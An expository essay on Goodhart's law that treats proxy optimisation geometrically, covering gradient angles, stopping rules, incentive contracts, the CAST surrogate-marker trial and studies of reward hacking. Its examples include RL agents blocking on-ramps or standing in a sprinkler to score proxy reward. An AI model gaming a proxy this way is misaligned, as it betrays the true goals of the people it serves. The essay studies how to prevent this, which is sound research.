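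Engineers face this choice when they design molecules or materials from a fixed set of past experiments. They fit a model, called a surrogate, to the results and then adjust the design to raise the surrogate's prediction. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue that the surrogate should match the true function's gradients but need not match its values, because adding a constant to a function doesn't move its optimum. They cite Hoang and others, who bound the performance of such a search in terms of the gap between the two gradients.

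A surrogate can be trained to match the true function's gradient without anyone measuring that gradient. Hoang and others train the surrogate so that its slope, added up along the line between two past experiments, equals the difference in their results. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) applies the same relation to neighbouring points and proves that minimising the error in it aligns the surrogate's gradient with the true function's. Both methods need results from the true function, preferably many. On a test function with four inputs, Fadhel and colleagues found that the error in the gradient grew significantly when they trained the surrogate on only a small part of 8,000 samples.

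The same question came up in a discussion of Goodhart's law on an online forum about AI safety. The person who started the discussion suspected that human approval is a good guide to human value when people sample plans at random, even a great many, but a poor one when they find plans by local search. Such a search might find ways to win approval that have little effect on value. The proposed test compares the target values of candidates with the same proxy score, some found by random sampling and others by local search.

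Two participants tried it on a toy problem. Their target was a neural network with ten inputs, trained on random data to make it irregular. Their proxy was a second network of the same design, trained on the target's values at only 50 points. They drew a million random points, moved a copy of each through 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and compared the moved points with unmoved ones that had the same proxy score. The moved points had fairly consistently lower target values. When they instead trained the proxy to match the target's gradient at the sampled points, the moved points had higher target values than the random ones. As a check, they also picked the best of 100 random points, which gave the same results as plain sampling, as it should.

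The experiment compares candidates with equal proxy scores, so it doesn't show that climbing the proxy lowered the target. It also used only one kind of random function, and a participant who tried random polynomials couldn't draw a useful conclusion from them. But it suggests that local search is not inherently worse than sampling, and that a lot depends on whether the proxy's slopes are right.

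Other participants gave arguments. One wrote the proxy M as the target U plus an error W. If the gradient of W is unrelated to that of U, then ∇M · ∇U averages |∇U|², which is positive, so following the proxy raises the target on average. In many dimensions, unrelated gradients are nearly perpendicular, so the tangent of the angle between ∇M and ∇U is approximately |∇W|/|∇U|. If the error is 5.7 times as steep as the target, the angle is about 80 degrees, and a small enough step along ∇M still raises the target.

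Another participant thought local search might be safer, because it tends to find broad peaks. A working rocket probably has many almost-working neighbours that lead up to it. A design that wins approval by spelling out a message to the evaluator is easily spoiled by small changes, so local search is less likely to reach it. A third participant doubted that random functions were the right model at all, since proxies usually fail because raising them sacrifices something else the target depends on.

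The effect of an error in the proxy's value also depends on the system trained on it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies a language model trained on a proxy reward that wrongly gives a mediocre answer a low score. This error can help by keeping the model from settling on the mediocre answer. But if the model represents the mediocre answer and the best one very similarly, it never learns to give the best answer with high probability.

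### One angle for the whole environment

In some problems, the proxy's gradient points in the same direction everywhere, and so does the target's, though the two directions may differ. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use this to explain why the target often rises at first and then falls as the agent optimises the proxy. They study agents in small artificial worlds with a finite number of states and actions. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For each policy, they list how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later times. The expected reward is the dot product of this list with the rewards.

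Both the true reward and the proxy reward are therefore linear functions of the list, so their gradients are constant and the angle between them is the same everywhere. This angle is measured within the space that achievable lists occupy. Since L is zero, curvature doesn't limit the length of a step. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the search starts away from any boundary, every step in the proxy's direction raises the true reward until the search reaches a boundary.

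The achievable lists form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. When the search reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it moves along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward. For example, suppose the true reward is 60 degrees from the proxy, and the direction pointing straight out through the face lies halfway between them. Before the search reaches the face, each unit of distance raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. Along the face, each unit raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

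The target can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the outward direction of the face, so a proxy closer to the target is safer. The risk of a fall grows with optimisation pressure, because the search meets one face after another and each turns its direction of travel further from the proxy's.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward falls as an agent optimises a proxy, using grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, branching trees and randomly generated environments. For each environment, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then blended them to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward fell at some stage in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to the future, but the number of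 states made no significant difference. The percentage applies only to this mixture of proxies and environments, and it counts falls of any size.

The same geometry shows when to stop. Suppose the true reward is known to be within an angle θ of the proxy. A step can't lower the true reward if its direction is within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's, because the step is then at most 90 degrees from the true reward. The agent should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the list falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the agent can continue until the rate has fallen by half, but if θ is 80 degrees, it must stop when the rate has fallen by 1.5%.

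In the same experiments the rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. Cliff-walking tasks lost the most. In the randomly generated environments, the average loss was about 10%, and more than half of the runs lost almost nothing. The rule loses reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even though the true reward might have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

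The rule depends above all on θ being an upper limit on how far the true reward is from the proxy. If the true reward is further away, the worst case is as bad as with no stopping rule. The rule's other assumption, that the proxy's rate of gain keeps declining, matters less because if it fails, the agent may stop at a poor point but still avoids a fall in the true reward. In practice, estimating the list of frequencies takes a lot of resources in large environments.

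One can change what the agent optimises instead of stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues show that the policy with the best worst-case reward maximises the part of the list that lies along the proxy, minus tan θ times the part at right angles to it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes a correlation r between the two rewards and obtains a similar objective, which is r times the proxy reward minus √(1 − r²) times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy in ways the proxy doesn't reward. If r is cos θ, the ratio of the two weights is again tan θ. At 80 degrees this ratio is 5.7, so the agent can make hardly any changes that the proxy doesn't reward.

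### Distortion as an angle

Economists reached the same geometry by studying pay. In a model that Feltham and Xie introduced in 1994, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can't observe the effort but can pay according to a performance measure. The tasks' effects on the employer's benefit form one vector, and their effects on the measure form another. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and the risk it imposes on the employee. He measures the alignment of the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them.

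Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the best contract achieves cos²θ of the surplus possible if the employer could pay for effort directly. This result assumes that the employee is risk-neutral and that the cost of effort is half the sum of its squares. The fraction is the same as in the descent inequality because the algebra is the same. The pay rate takes the place of the step size, and the rising cost of effort takes the place of the target's curvature.

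A teacher can explain ideas or drill exam questions. Each unit of explaining adds 2 to learning and 1 to the score, and each unit of drilling adds 1 to learning and 2 to the score. The cosine between (2, 1) and (1, 2) is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees, so paying for scores achieves at most 64% of the possible surplus. The teacher drills twice as much as they explain, but it would be best to explain twice as much as they drill.

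Budde also shows that the angle depends on how burdensome effort is for the employee. In one of his examples, only the first of two tasks produces the benefit, but the measure counts both equally. The vectors are therefore 45 degrees apart, which suggests a loss of half the surplus. If doing one task makes the other easier, the resulting efforts are closer to the ideal than that angle suggests, and the measure achieves three quarters of the surplus. Schnedler (2006) shows in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* that when tasks differ in difficulty and the employee dislikes risk, the best of several equally responsive measures may be almost at right angles to the employer's benefit.

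A gradient search has the same weakness, since the angle between two gradients depends on the units. Suppose an extra hour of lessons adds 2 points of learning and 1 point to the test score, while an extra hour of project work adds 1 point of learning but takes 1 point off the score. A gradient step on scores adds an hour of lessons for each hour of project work it removes, which raises learning by 1 point. If lessons are recorded in half-hours instead, each unit adds only half a point to the score, so the same rule adds a quarter of an hour of lessons for each hour of project work it removes. Learning then falls by half a point, although only the units have changed. The angle between a proxy and a target therefore has a definite meaning only once we have chosen how to measure the search's steps.

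The strength of a proxy's signal can matter as well as its direction. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves this for a common training method, in which developers collect a model's attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. If they judge success by a proxy, the gain in the true objective at each decision equals the gain from judging by the true objective, multiplied by two factors. The first is the variation in the proxy's success rate between the available actions, relative to its average, divided by the same quantity for the true objective. The second is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the proxy and under the true objective. If the proxy has three times the relative variation and the correlation is 0.5, the gain is 1.5 times as large.

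In Russo's example, an agent chooses among 100 options. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5, with individual rewards often close to 0 or 1. An agent trained to get rewards above a moderately high threshold finds the reliable option much faster than one trained on the rewards themselves. If the threshold is set higher still, the erratic options exceed it more often than the reliable one does, so the correlation between exceeding the threshold and average reward breaks down, and training makes the agent worse.

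### Evidence about an angle nobody can measure

The angle depends on ∇U, which by assumption nobody can measure, and the limit L on the target's curvature is unknown for the same reason. The condition would be useless if only someone who already knew the target could check it.

The sign of ∇U · g depends only on the target's slope along g, the direction that improves the proxy, so one doesn't need the whole of ∇U. When the target is measurable but hard to measure, two measurements are enough to test the sign, one before and one after a stretch of proxy improvement, even if the system has a billion parameters. Karpathy ran this kind of test by trying the agent's accumulated edits on the larger model. The result holds only over a limited distance, though. In the 80-degree example, the target's slope along the proxy direction starts at 0.174 and can fall by 1 for each unit of distance, so it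 may reach zero after a move of 0.174.

One can also check a sample of the proxy's judgements. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) considers language models trained partly on cheap substitute rewards and gives a formula for the angle between the resulting gradient and the one that true rewards would produce:

cos θ = AᵀKÂ / √(AᵀKA × ÂᵀKÂ)

Here A lists how far each answer's true reward is above or below the group's average, Â does the same for the substitute reward, and K measures how much the answers' effects on the model's parameters overlap. In the simplest case, where the effects are equally strong and don't overlap, the formula reduces to an ordinary correlation. For example, if four of eight answers are right and the substitute reward misjudges one right answer and one wrong one, the two rewards agree on six answers and disagree on two, so the cosine is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5 and the angle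 is 60 degrees. Marking the eight answers correctly is therefore enough to find the angle for that question.

If nobody can measure the target, a better measure than the proxy can help bound the angle between proxy and target. That angle is at most the angle between the proxy and the better measure plus the angle between the better measure and the target. If these are 40 and 30 degrees, following the proxy is safe for small steps. If they are 50 and 45, it may not be. Experiments can determine the angle between the proxy and the better measure, but not the angle between the better measure and the target. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle between proxy and target from expert judgement or, if the proxy was learned from data, from the learning method and the amount of data.

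A proof can sometimes take the place of measuring the target. In *Proxy Convexity*, Frei and Gu (2022) give conditions under which gradient descent on one function also lowers another. In one version, if the gradient of a function f can be small only where a second function g is close to or below some level ξ, then descent on f, with a suitable step size, must at some point bring g to within any chosen margin of ξ. (They call g the proxy, although here it is the target.) They use this to explain why training a neural network classifier on a smooth loss also reduces its error rate, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Descent on f can succeed even if g rises on some steps. However, the proof requires an exact mathematical relation between the two functions, which schools, unlike classifiers, don't have.

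Karwowski and colleagues also describe a search that requests more information only when it needs it. The agent improves the proxy until the next step might lower some reward within the angle. It then consults a resource-intensive source that returns a better proxy and a smaller angle, and continues. They prove that this reaches the optimum for the true reward after a finite number of consultations, provided that the source can eventually make the angle arbitrarily small. No such source exists for a target that can never be checked, so any limit on the angle has to come from knowledge of how the proxy works. A teacher who knows which past-paper questions reward memory and which require understanding has some of that knowledge, but rarely enough to estimate the angle in degrees.

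## What monotonicity guarantees and where it fails

The angle between two gradients describes one small step, and it can change after every move. A monotone relationship would be more useful, because it would cover the whole range that a search visits. But people who call a proxy monotone may mean any of three things:

- the proxy is a strictly increasing function of the target, so that more learning always brings a higher score;
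- the target rises with each feature that the proxy measures, so that better reading means more learning if nothing else changes;
- no step of the improvement procedure lowers the target.

### Proxies that keep the target's order

Suppose M(x) = f(U(x)) for every state x, where f is strictly increasing. Then M(x) is greater than M(y) exactly when U(x) is greater than U(y), so the two rankings are identical. In any set of states available to the school, the same one ranks highest under both. Methods that use only rankings therefore make the same choices with the proxy M as they would with the target U.

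Monotonicity guarantees less for gradient ascent. By the chain rule, ∇M = f′(U)∇U, so wherever f′ is positive the two gradients point in the same direction, but a step along ∇M may be too long. With U = −x²/2 and a step size of 0.5, each step of ascent on U halves x. A step of ascent on M = 10U takes x to −4x, which is further from the peak. M also falls, so anyone watching the proxy will notice.

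Requiring that M = f(U) is severe, because any two states with equal learning must then have equal scores. A test doesn't meet this requirement if a school can raise its scores by drilling past papers without improving learning. Relationships like this mostly occur where somebody has deliberately transformed a known quantity, as when statisticians maximise the logarithm of a probability instead of the probability itself. If f is monotone but not strictly so, as on a test where every good pupil gets full marks, the best state for learning still has the top score, but other states can share that score, and we can't tell from the scores which is best.

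### What changes under chance

A proxy that ranks outcomes in the same order as the target can still lead to the wrong choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the proxy M is the square of the target U, and one teaching method reliably produces a learning level of 5, while another produces either 0 or 9. Someone maximising the expected proxy would take the gamble whenever the chance of a 9 exceeded 31%, but someone maximising the expected target would take it only above 56%. At 35%, maximising the proxy therefore means choosing the gamble, which yields an average learning level of 3.15 instead of 5.

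Squaring exaggerates high outcomes and so favours gambles. A function that flattens out at the top, such as a square root, favours safe options instead. Only a positive linear rescaling, M = aU + b with a greater than zero, ranks every gamble correctly. To see why, suppose the target runs from 0 to 10. A sure 7 is worth exactly as much as a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 0, so the proxy must rate them equally:

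f(7) = 0.3 f(0) + 0.7 f(10)

The same argument applies to every value between 0 and 10, so they all lie on the straight line between f(0) and f(10).

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that decision theorists normally treat a utility function as fixed only up to such a rescaling. Some claims about proxies need even less structure, because they depend only on how the target ranks states. For example, "the search ended in a worse state than it started in" remains true under any strictly increasing transformation of the target, but a claim about how much the search lost generally does not.

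Averaging over people has the same effect as averaging over chances. Suppose the pass mark is 60, so no pupil can go from a pass to a fail by learning more. If one pupil's level of learning rises from 58 to 61 and another's falls from 80 to 62, the pass rate rises from 50% to 100% while average learning falls from 69 to 61.5.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is usually a gamble, because it can lead to different outcomes on different occasions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the agent may choose any randomised policy, only rescalings of the true reward are unhackable, apart from trivial cases such as a proxy that rates everything equally. They conclude that a proxy must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimise, but acknowledge that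 their definition is conservative, because a single such change makes a proxy hackable even if no realistic search would make it.

### Targets that rise with each measured feature

Suppose learning rises with reading skill and with arithmetic skill, and a test measures both. Then a change that improves one skill without harming the other, or anything else that affects learning, must raise learning. The staff don't need to know how much each skill contributes.

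The staff do need to know how much each skill counts towards learning when a change improves one at the other's expense. Neth mentions proxies that add up the right features with the wrong weights. If reading counts three times as much as arithmetic towards learning, but the test weights them equally, a timetable that raises arithmetic by 2 points and lowers reading by 1 raises the score by 1 and lowers learning by 1. The staff could refuse any change that lowers either skill, but they would then also refuse one that raises reading by 2 points and lowers arithmetic by 1, which raises learning by 5. The rule becomes stricter as the list of features grows. If each of ten features is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the rest, a change has a 1 in 1,024 chance of raising all ten. And when time or money is limited, raising the measured features can take resources from features the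 test leaves out.

### Procedures that never lower the target

A procedure can be safe even if the proxy and the target are not monotonically related overall. Suppose the search is at x₀, and someone has a function g that lies below the target everywhere and touches it at the current point, so that g(x) ≤ U(x) for every x and g(x₀) = U(x₀). Let the search move to x₁, the highest point of g. Then

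U(x₁) ≥ g(x₁) ≥ g(x₀) = U(x₀)

The target can't fall. The search then builds a new g that touches the target at x₁, and repeats. The expectation-maximisation algorithm, which statisticians use to fit models to incomplete data, works this way. Its target is the probability that the model gives to the observed data, which depends only on the model and the data statisticians already have.

When the target is hidden, the difficulty is building g. Suppose U has a value of 10 at the current point, a slope of 3, and a slope that changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then g = 10 + 3d − d², where d is the distance moved, is never above U. It peaks at d = 1.5 with a value of 12.25, so moving there raises the target by at least 2.25. Finding the peak doesn't require the value 10, because shifting g up or down doesn't move the peak, but it does require the slope. U − g is zero at the current point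 and never negative, so it has a minimum there, and if both functions are smooth, g must have exactly the target's gradient at that point. If the true slope were −1 instead of 3, the same move could lower the target to 6.25.

Some training methods guarantee steady progress without any such knowledge, but only in the quantity the developers measure. Russo proves that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, if done exactly, never lowers its success rate. Progress can still almost stop. Take a model that chooses equally often between a method that works 49.5% of the time and one that works 50.5% of the time. After one round, it chooses them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available gain. If success means passing a test, Russo's theorem guarantees only that the pass rate won't fall, and learning may still decline.

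A more modest rule is to stop when the target starts to fall and look for a better proxy. It requires knowing only whether the target is rising or falling. Neth considers this plausible in public policy, where people may have an overall sense that things are getting worse. The rule doesn't guarantee improvement, since the target may fall from the first step.

### Correlation as a substitute

Most people who choose a proxy can't establish any of these properties, so they rely on a correlation. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If test scores have a correlation of 0.6 with marks in a long oral examination, and the oral marks have a correlation of 0.6 with learning, the correlation between scores and learning can still be negative, as low as −0.28.

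To construct such a case, scale every quantity to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Let E be the time a pupil spends on drills, uncorrelated with the oral mark, and let

score = 0.6 × oral + 0.8 × E

learning = 0.6 × oral − 0.8 × E

Each has a correlation of 0.6 with the oral mark, and their correlation with each other is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. In general, if the two known correlations are r and s, the third lies between rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)). For positive r and s, the lower limit is above zero only if r² + s² is greater than 1, so two equal correlations must each exceed 0.71. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so the worst case is the same as for gradients. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 53 degrees, and two such angles add up to 106 degrees. In a chain of three equal correlations, each must exceed 0.87 to guarantee a positive correlation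 between the two ends.

The worst case may be rare. If the other influences on the score are unrelated to the other influences on learning, the correlation between score and learning is 0.36. But drilling affects both, and people who try to raise a score look for activities like it.

A perfect correlation can also give the wrong sign for the effect of an action. Suppose untreated patients survive one year for each point on a blood marker, and treated patients survive two years fewer than untreated patients with the same reading. The correlation between marker and survival is 1 within each group. If the treatment raises every patient's marker by one point, it shortens each patient's life by a year.

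### A marker that improved while patients died

Something like this happened in cardiology. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats would reduce sudden death. According to Veeva's listing of the trial's design, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. The investigators first gave the drugs openly to find out who responded, then randomly assigned only the responders to a drug or a placebo, double-blind.

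The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients taking them were dying. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about 48 extra deaths per thousand patients treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but the investigators stopped that part early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

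During screening, the investigators had already seen the drugs suppress the extra beats in the patients they went on to randomise, so a lack of effect on the marker can't explain why the drugs failed.

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. A surrogate here is a marker that stands in for the outcome, not a function that lies below the target. The paradox occurs when a treatment improves the marker on average and improving the marker benefits patients on average, yet the treatment harms patients on average. This definition requires more than CAST showed, because nobody had established that suppressing the beats was itself beneficial. The paper also showed that the paradox is possible even if the treatment has no side effects and works entirely through the marker.

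Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce an invented example from that paper, also about antiarrhythmic drugs. The patients belong to two groups that doctors can't tell apart:

| Share of patients | Suppressed without drug | Suppressed with drug | Survival if not suppressed | Survival if suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
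| 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Overall, the drug raises the suppression rate by 62 percentage points, and suppression raises survival by 30 points. If nothing hidden affected both suppression and survival, we could multiply these effects and expect the drug to raise survival by 19 points. Instead, survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%, because the drug increases suppression in the large group, where suppression hardly affects survival, and reduces it in the small group, where survival depends on it.

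A school could make the same mistake with a programme that improves attendance among pupils who would have learned the material anyway but drives away a few who depend on lessons. Attendance would rise, but learning could fall, even though attendance helps pupils learn on average.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox requires at least one of three faults. The treatment may harm patients by a route that bypasses the marker. An unrecorded factor may affect both the marker and the outcome. Or the people whose marker improves with treatment may not be the ones who benefit from that improvement. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives an example of the first fault, a cancer treatment with a risk of lethal toxicity. If that risk grows in proportion to the benefit through the marker, improving the marker may not improve survival.

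The best-known condition for a valid marker was proposed by the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989. It requires that, among patients with the same marker value, the outcome be statistically independent of the treatment. For a yes-or-no marker in a randomised trial, the treatment's effect on survival then equals the change in the share of patients with the marker multiplied by the survival gap between patients with and without it. If suppression rises from 40% to 90% and the survival rate is 6 percentage points higher among suppressed patients, overall survival rises by 3 points. But Chen and colleagues found that Prentice's condition doesn't rule out the paradox as they define it. The survival gap can be negative because a hidden cause can make patients with the better marker die more often, even though improving the marker helps them.

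Checking Prentice's condition would have exposed the problem in the invented example, because among patients without suppression, 97% survive off the drug and only 10% survive on it. But to check this, researchers would have to record deaths among treated patients, and those records would show directly that the drug kills.

A marker measured on a scale brings back the problem of gambles. Suppose survival is 50% at a marker value of 0, 90% at 5 and 95% at 12. Without treatment every patient is at 5, and with treatment half are at 0 and half at 12. The average marker rises from 5 to 6, while survival falls from 90% to 72.5%. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, which it credits to Parast and others, that exclude such cases:

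- in both the treated and the untreated group, patients with higher marker values tend to have better outcomes;
- for every marker value, at least as many treated as untreated patients are above it;
- at any given marker value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The proof takes two steps. The first gives the untreated patients the treated group's marker values, without changing how outcomes depend on the marker. By the first two conditions, their outcomes can't get worse on average. The second step replaces the untreated relationship between marker and outcome with the treated one, which by the third condition can't make outcomes worse either. The third condition probably failed in CAST. A trial that records only the marker can test the second condition, but testing the other two requires data on outcomes under the treatment.

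Chen and colleagues gave conditions that involve the hidden causes themselves. If the treatment works only through the marker, it is enough that, within every group of patients who share the same hidden causes, the treatment doesn't worsen the marker and a better marker doesn't worsen the outcome. Yin and colleagues object that nobody can test this, since nobody has recorded the hidden causes. They derive a criterion that researchers can check with marker data from the new trial, outcome data from earlier patients on the standard treatment, and an estimate of the marker's average causal effect. For a yes-or-no marker through which the whole treatment effect passes, that causal effect must exceed the smaller of two numbers:

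- the share of treated patients with a bad marker, plus the share of untreated patients who have a good marker and a good outcome;
- twice that share of untreated patients, plus the share who have a bad marker and a bad outcome.

In the invented example, the marker's effect is 0.30, which is below the smaller number, 0.37, so the criterion correctly does not rule out harm. If the effect is below the threshold, some set of hidden causes consistent with the same data would produce the paradox, so no analysis of those data could rule it out. Ruling out harm therefore depends on the size of the marker's effect as well as its direction.

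All these criteria concern averages, so a treatment can meet every one of them and still harm some patients whose marker improves. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work by Ma and others that bounds the proportion of such patients.

### Correlation with a limit on how far to go

A correlation observed under ordinary behaviour can still support a guarantee if the search stays close to that behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives such a guarantee for reinforcement learning. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reward training. A proxy is r-correlated if its rewards have a positive correlation r with the true rewards across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised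 for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and the optimised policy makes self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway then flows freely, but the cars behind the self-driving ones never get on.

Human drivers almost never block an on-ramp, so the correlation under human driving is little evidence of what happens when cars do block one. Laidlaw and colleagues use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence to measure how far a new policy departs from the base policy. For each combination of situation and action, they square the change in frequency and divide it by the old frequency, then add up the results. Raising a behaviour from 1% to 11% gives a divergence of about 1, while raising one from 0.01% to 10% gives about 100. The divergence is infinite if the new policy does something that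 the base policy never does.

Write G for the gain in true reward over the base policy and P for the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Their theorem is

G ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The proof splits the proxy reward into r times the true reward and a remainder with mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at divergence χ² from the base policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

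With r = 0.6, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at a divergence of 1 must gain at least a third of a standard deviation of true reward. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the theorem allows a loss of up to one standard deviation of true reward. The theorem guarantees a gain in true reward only while the proxy gain exceeds 0.8 times the square root of the divergence. The factor 0.8 is the sine of the 53-degree angle whose cosine is 0.6, and the same sine appears in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule.

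The right-hand side of the theorem is zero at the base policy and never exceeds the true gain, so it is another function that touches the target from below. Maximising it can't produce a policy that does worse on the target than the base policy. Its gradient need not match the target's, because the square root gives it a kink at the base policy. It requires r instead, which developers could estimate by having experts judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour. If nobody can judge the target even on that behaviour, developers would have to guess r.

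A bound that holds for every true reward with the same correlation to the proxy may not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every correlation r between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. They also prove that, for every r, there are problems in which maximising the bound gives the best possible policy.

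Developers often penalise an agent for changing how it acts in each situation. The paper proves that no such penalty can guarantee safety in general, because small changes in action can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually leads to dangerous glucose levels. The χ² penalty therefore applies to both the agent's actions and the situations it reaches.

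Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on five tasks. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of some decisions, and the diabetes proxy prioritised the price of insulin. In a small grid world, the proxy rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered to it. In the language model task, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives median true rewards. Higher is better, and each row has its own units.

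| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Every proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising any of them without a penalty lowered the true reward. With the penalty, the agents did better than the base policy on all five tasks. They achieved about 85% of the available improvement on the traffic and diabetes tasks but only 11% on the pandemic task. For the language model, the usual penalty, which uses KL divergence instead, did almost as well, scoring 16.81.

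For the penalised results, the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. Developers who can't measure the target would have to set the strength from an estimate of r, and reward hacking returns if the penalty is too weak.

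## Features the proxy leaves out

When time and money are limited, a school judged on reading and arithmetic may cut music, sport and history to teach more of both. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this problem mathematically and asked when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

In the model, a state of the world is a list of feature values, such as reading skill and hours of music. The target U rises with every feature. The proxy M rises with some features and doesn't depend on the rest, which are called the unmentioned features. Each state has a cost, which also rises with every feature and can't exceed a fixed budget. Each feature has a lower bound, such as zero hours of music.

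Under Theorem 1, a search that settles at the highest proxy value the budget allows leaves every unmentioned feature at its lower bound. To prove this, suppose the school has reached that value but still teaches two hours of music. A small cut to music frees part of the budget. Because cost changes continuously, the school can spend the freed amount on a small improvement in reading. The proxy does not depend on music and rises with reading, so it goes up, which contradicts the assumption that it was already at its highest.

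The proof doesn't use U or assume anything about how the search moves. It therefore covers hill-climbing, gradient ascent and any other method that reaches the proxy's maximum, but it doesn't show how long they take.

The result assumes that increasing any feature uses more resources. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a referee complained that the paper depended heavily on assumptions of this kind. Suppose that pupils concentrate better after some exercise, so that the highest reading score a school can reach is 10 − (y − 2)², where y is the weekly hours of sport. The best score then requires two hours of sport, even though the score doesn't count sport. If the target is the score plus y, its maximum is 12.25, and a school that optimises the score alone still reaches 12. Features the proxy leaves out fall to their minimum only if cutting them always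 frees something that can raise the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its target is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The target is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and nothing can go below zero, full optimisation brings those two to 7.07 each and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.14. When the researchers simulated the service with high diversity and well-being at the start, the target rose, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting value whichever two features the proxy included.

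### An example with two features

Neth gives a smaller example that one can follow by hand. The features are x and y, which might be happiness and beauty, and neither can go below zero. The target is U = x + y, the proxy is M = x, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best state is x = y = log₂10, or about 3.32, where U is 6.64.

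Suppose the search starts at x = 3 and y = 3, which uses 16 of the budget of 20. Gradient ascent on M raises x and leaves y alone until the budget runs out at x = log₂12, or about 3.58, which raises U from 6 to about 6.58. After that, the search can raise x only by lowering y. It ends at y = 0 and x = log₂19, where U has fallen to about 4.25.

Once the budget is spent, any small changes must satisfy 2^x dx + 2^y dy = 0. Raising x by a small amount therefore lowers y by 2^(x−y) times as much, and the target changes at the rate

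dU/dx = 1 − 2^(x−y)

This is positive while x is below y, zero when they are equal, and negative afterwards.

| x | y | U | Rate at which U changes as x rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | +1 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | −0.5 once the budget is spent |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | −3 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | −8 |
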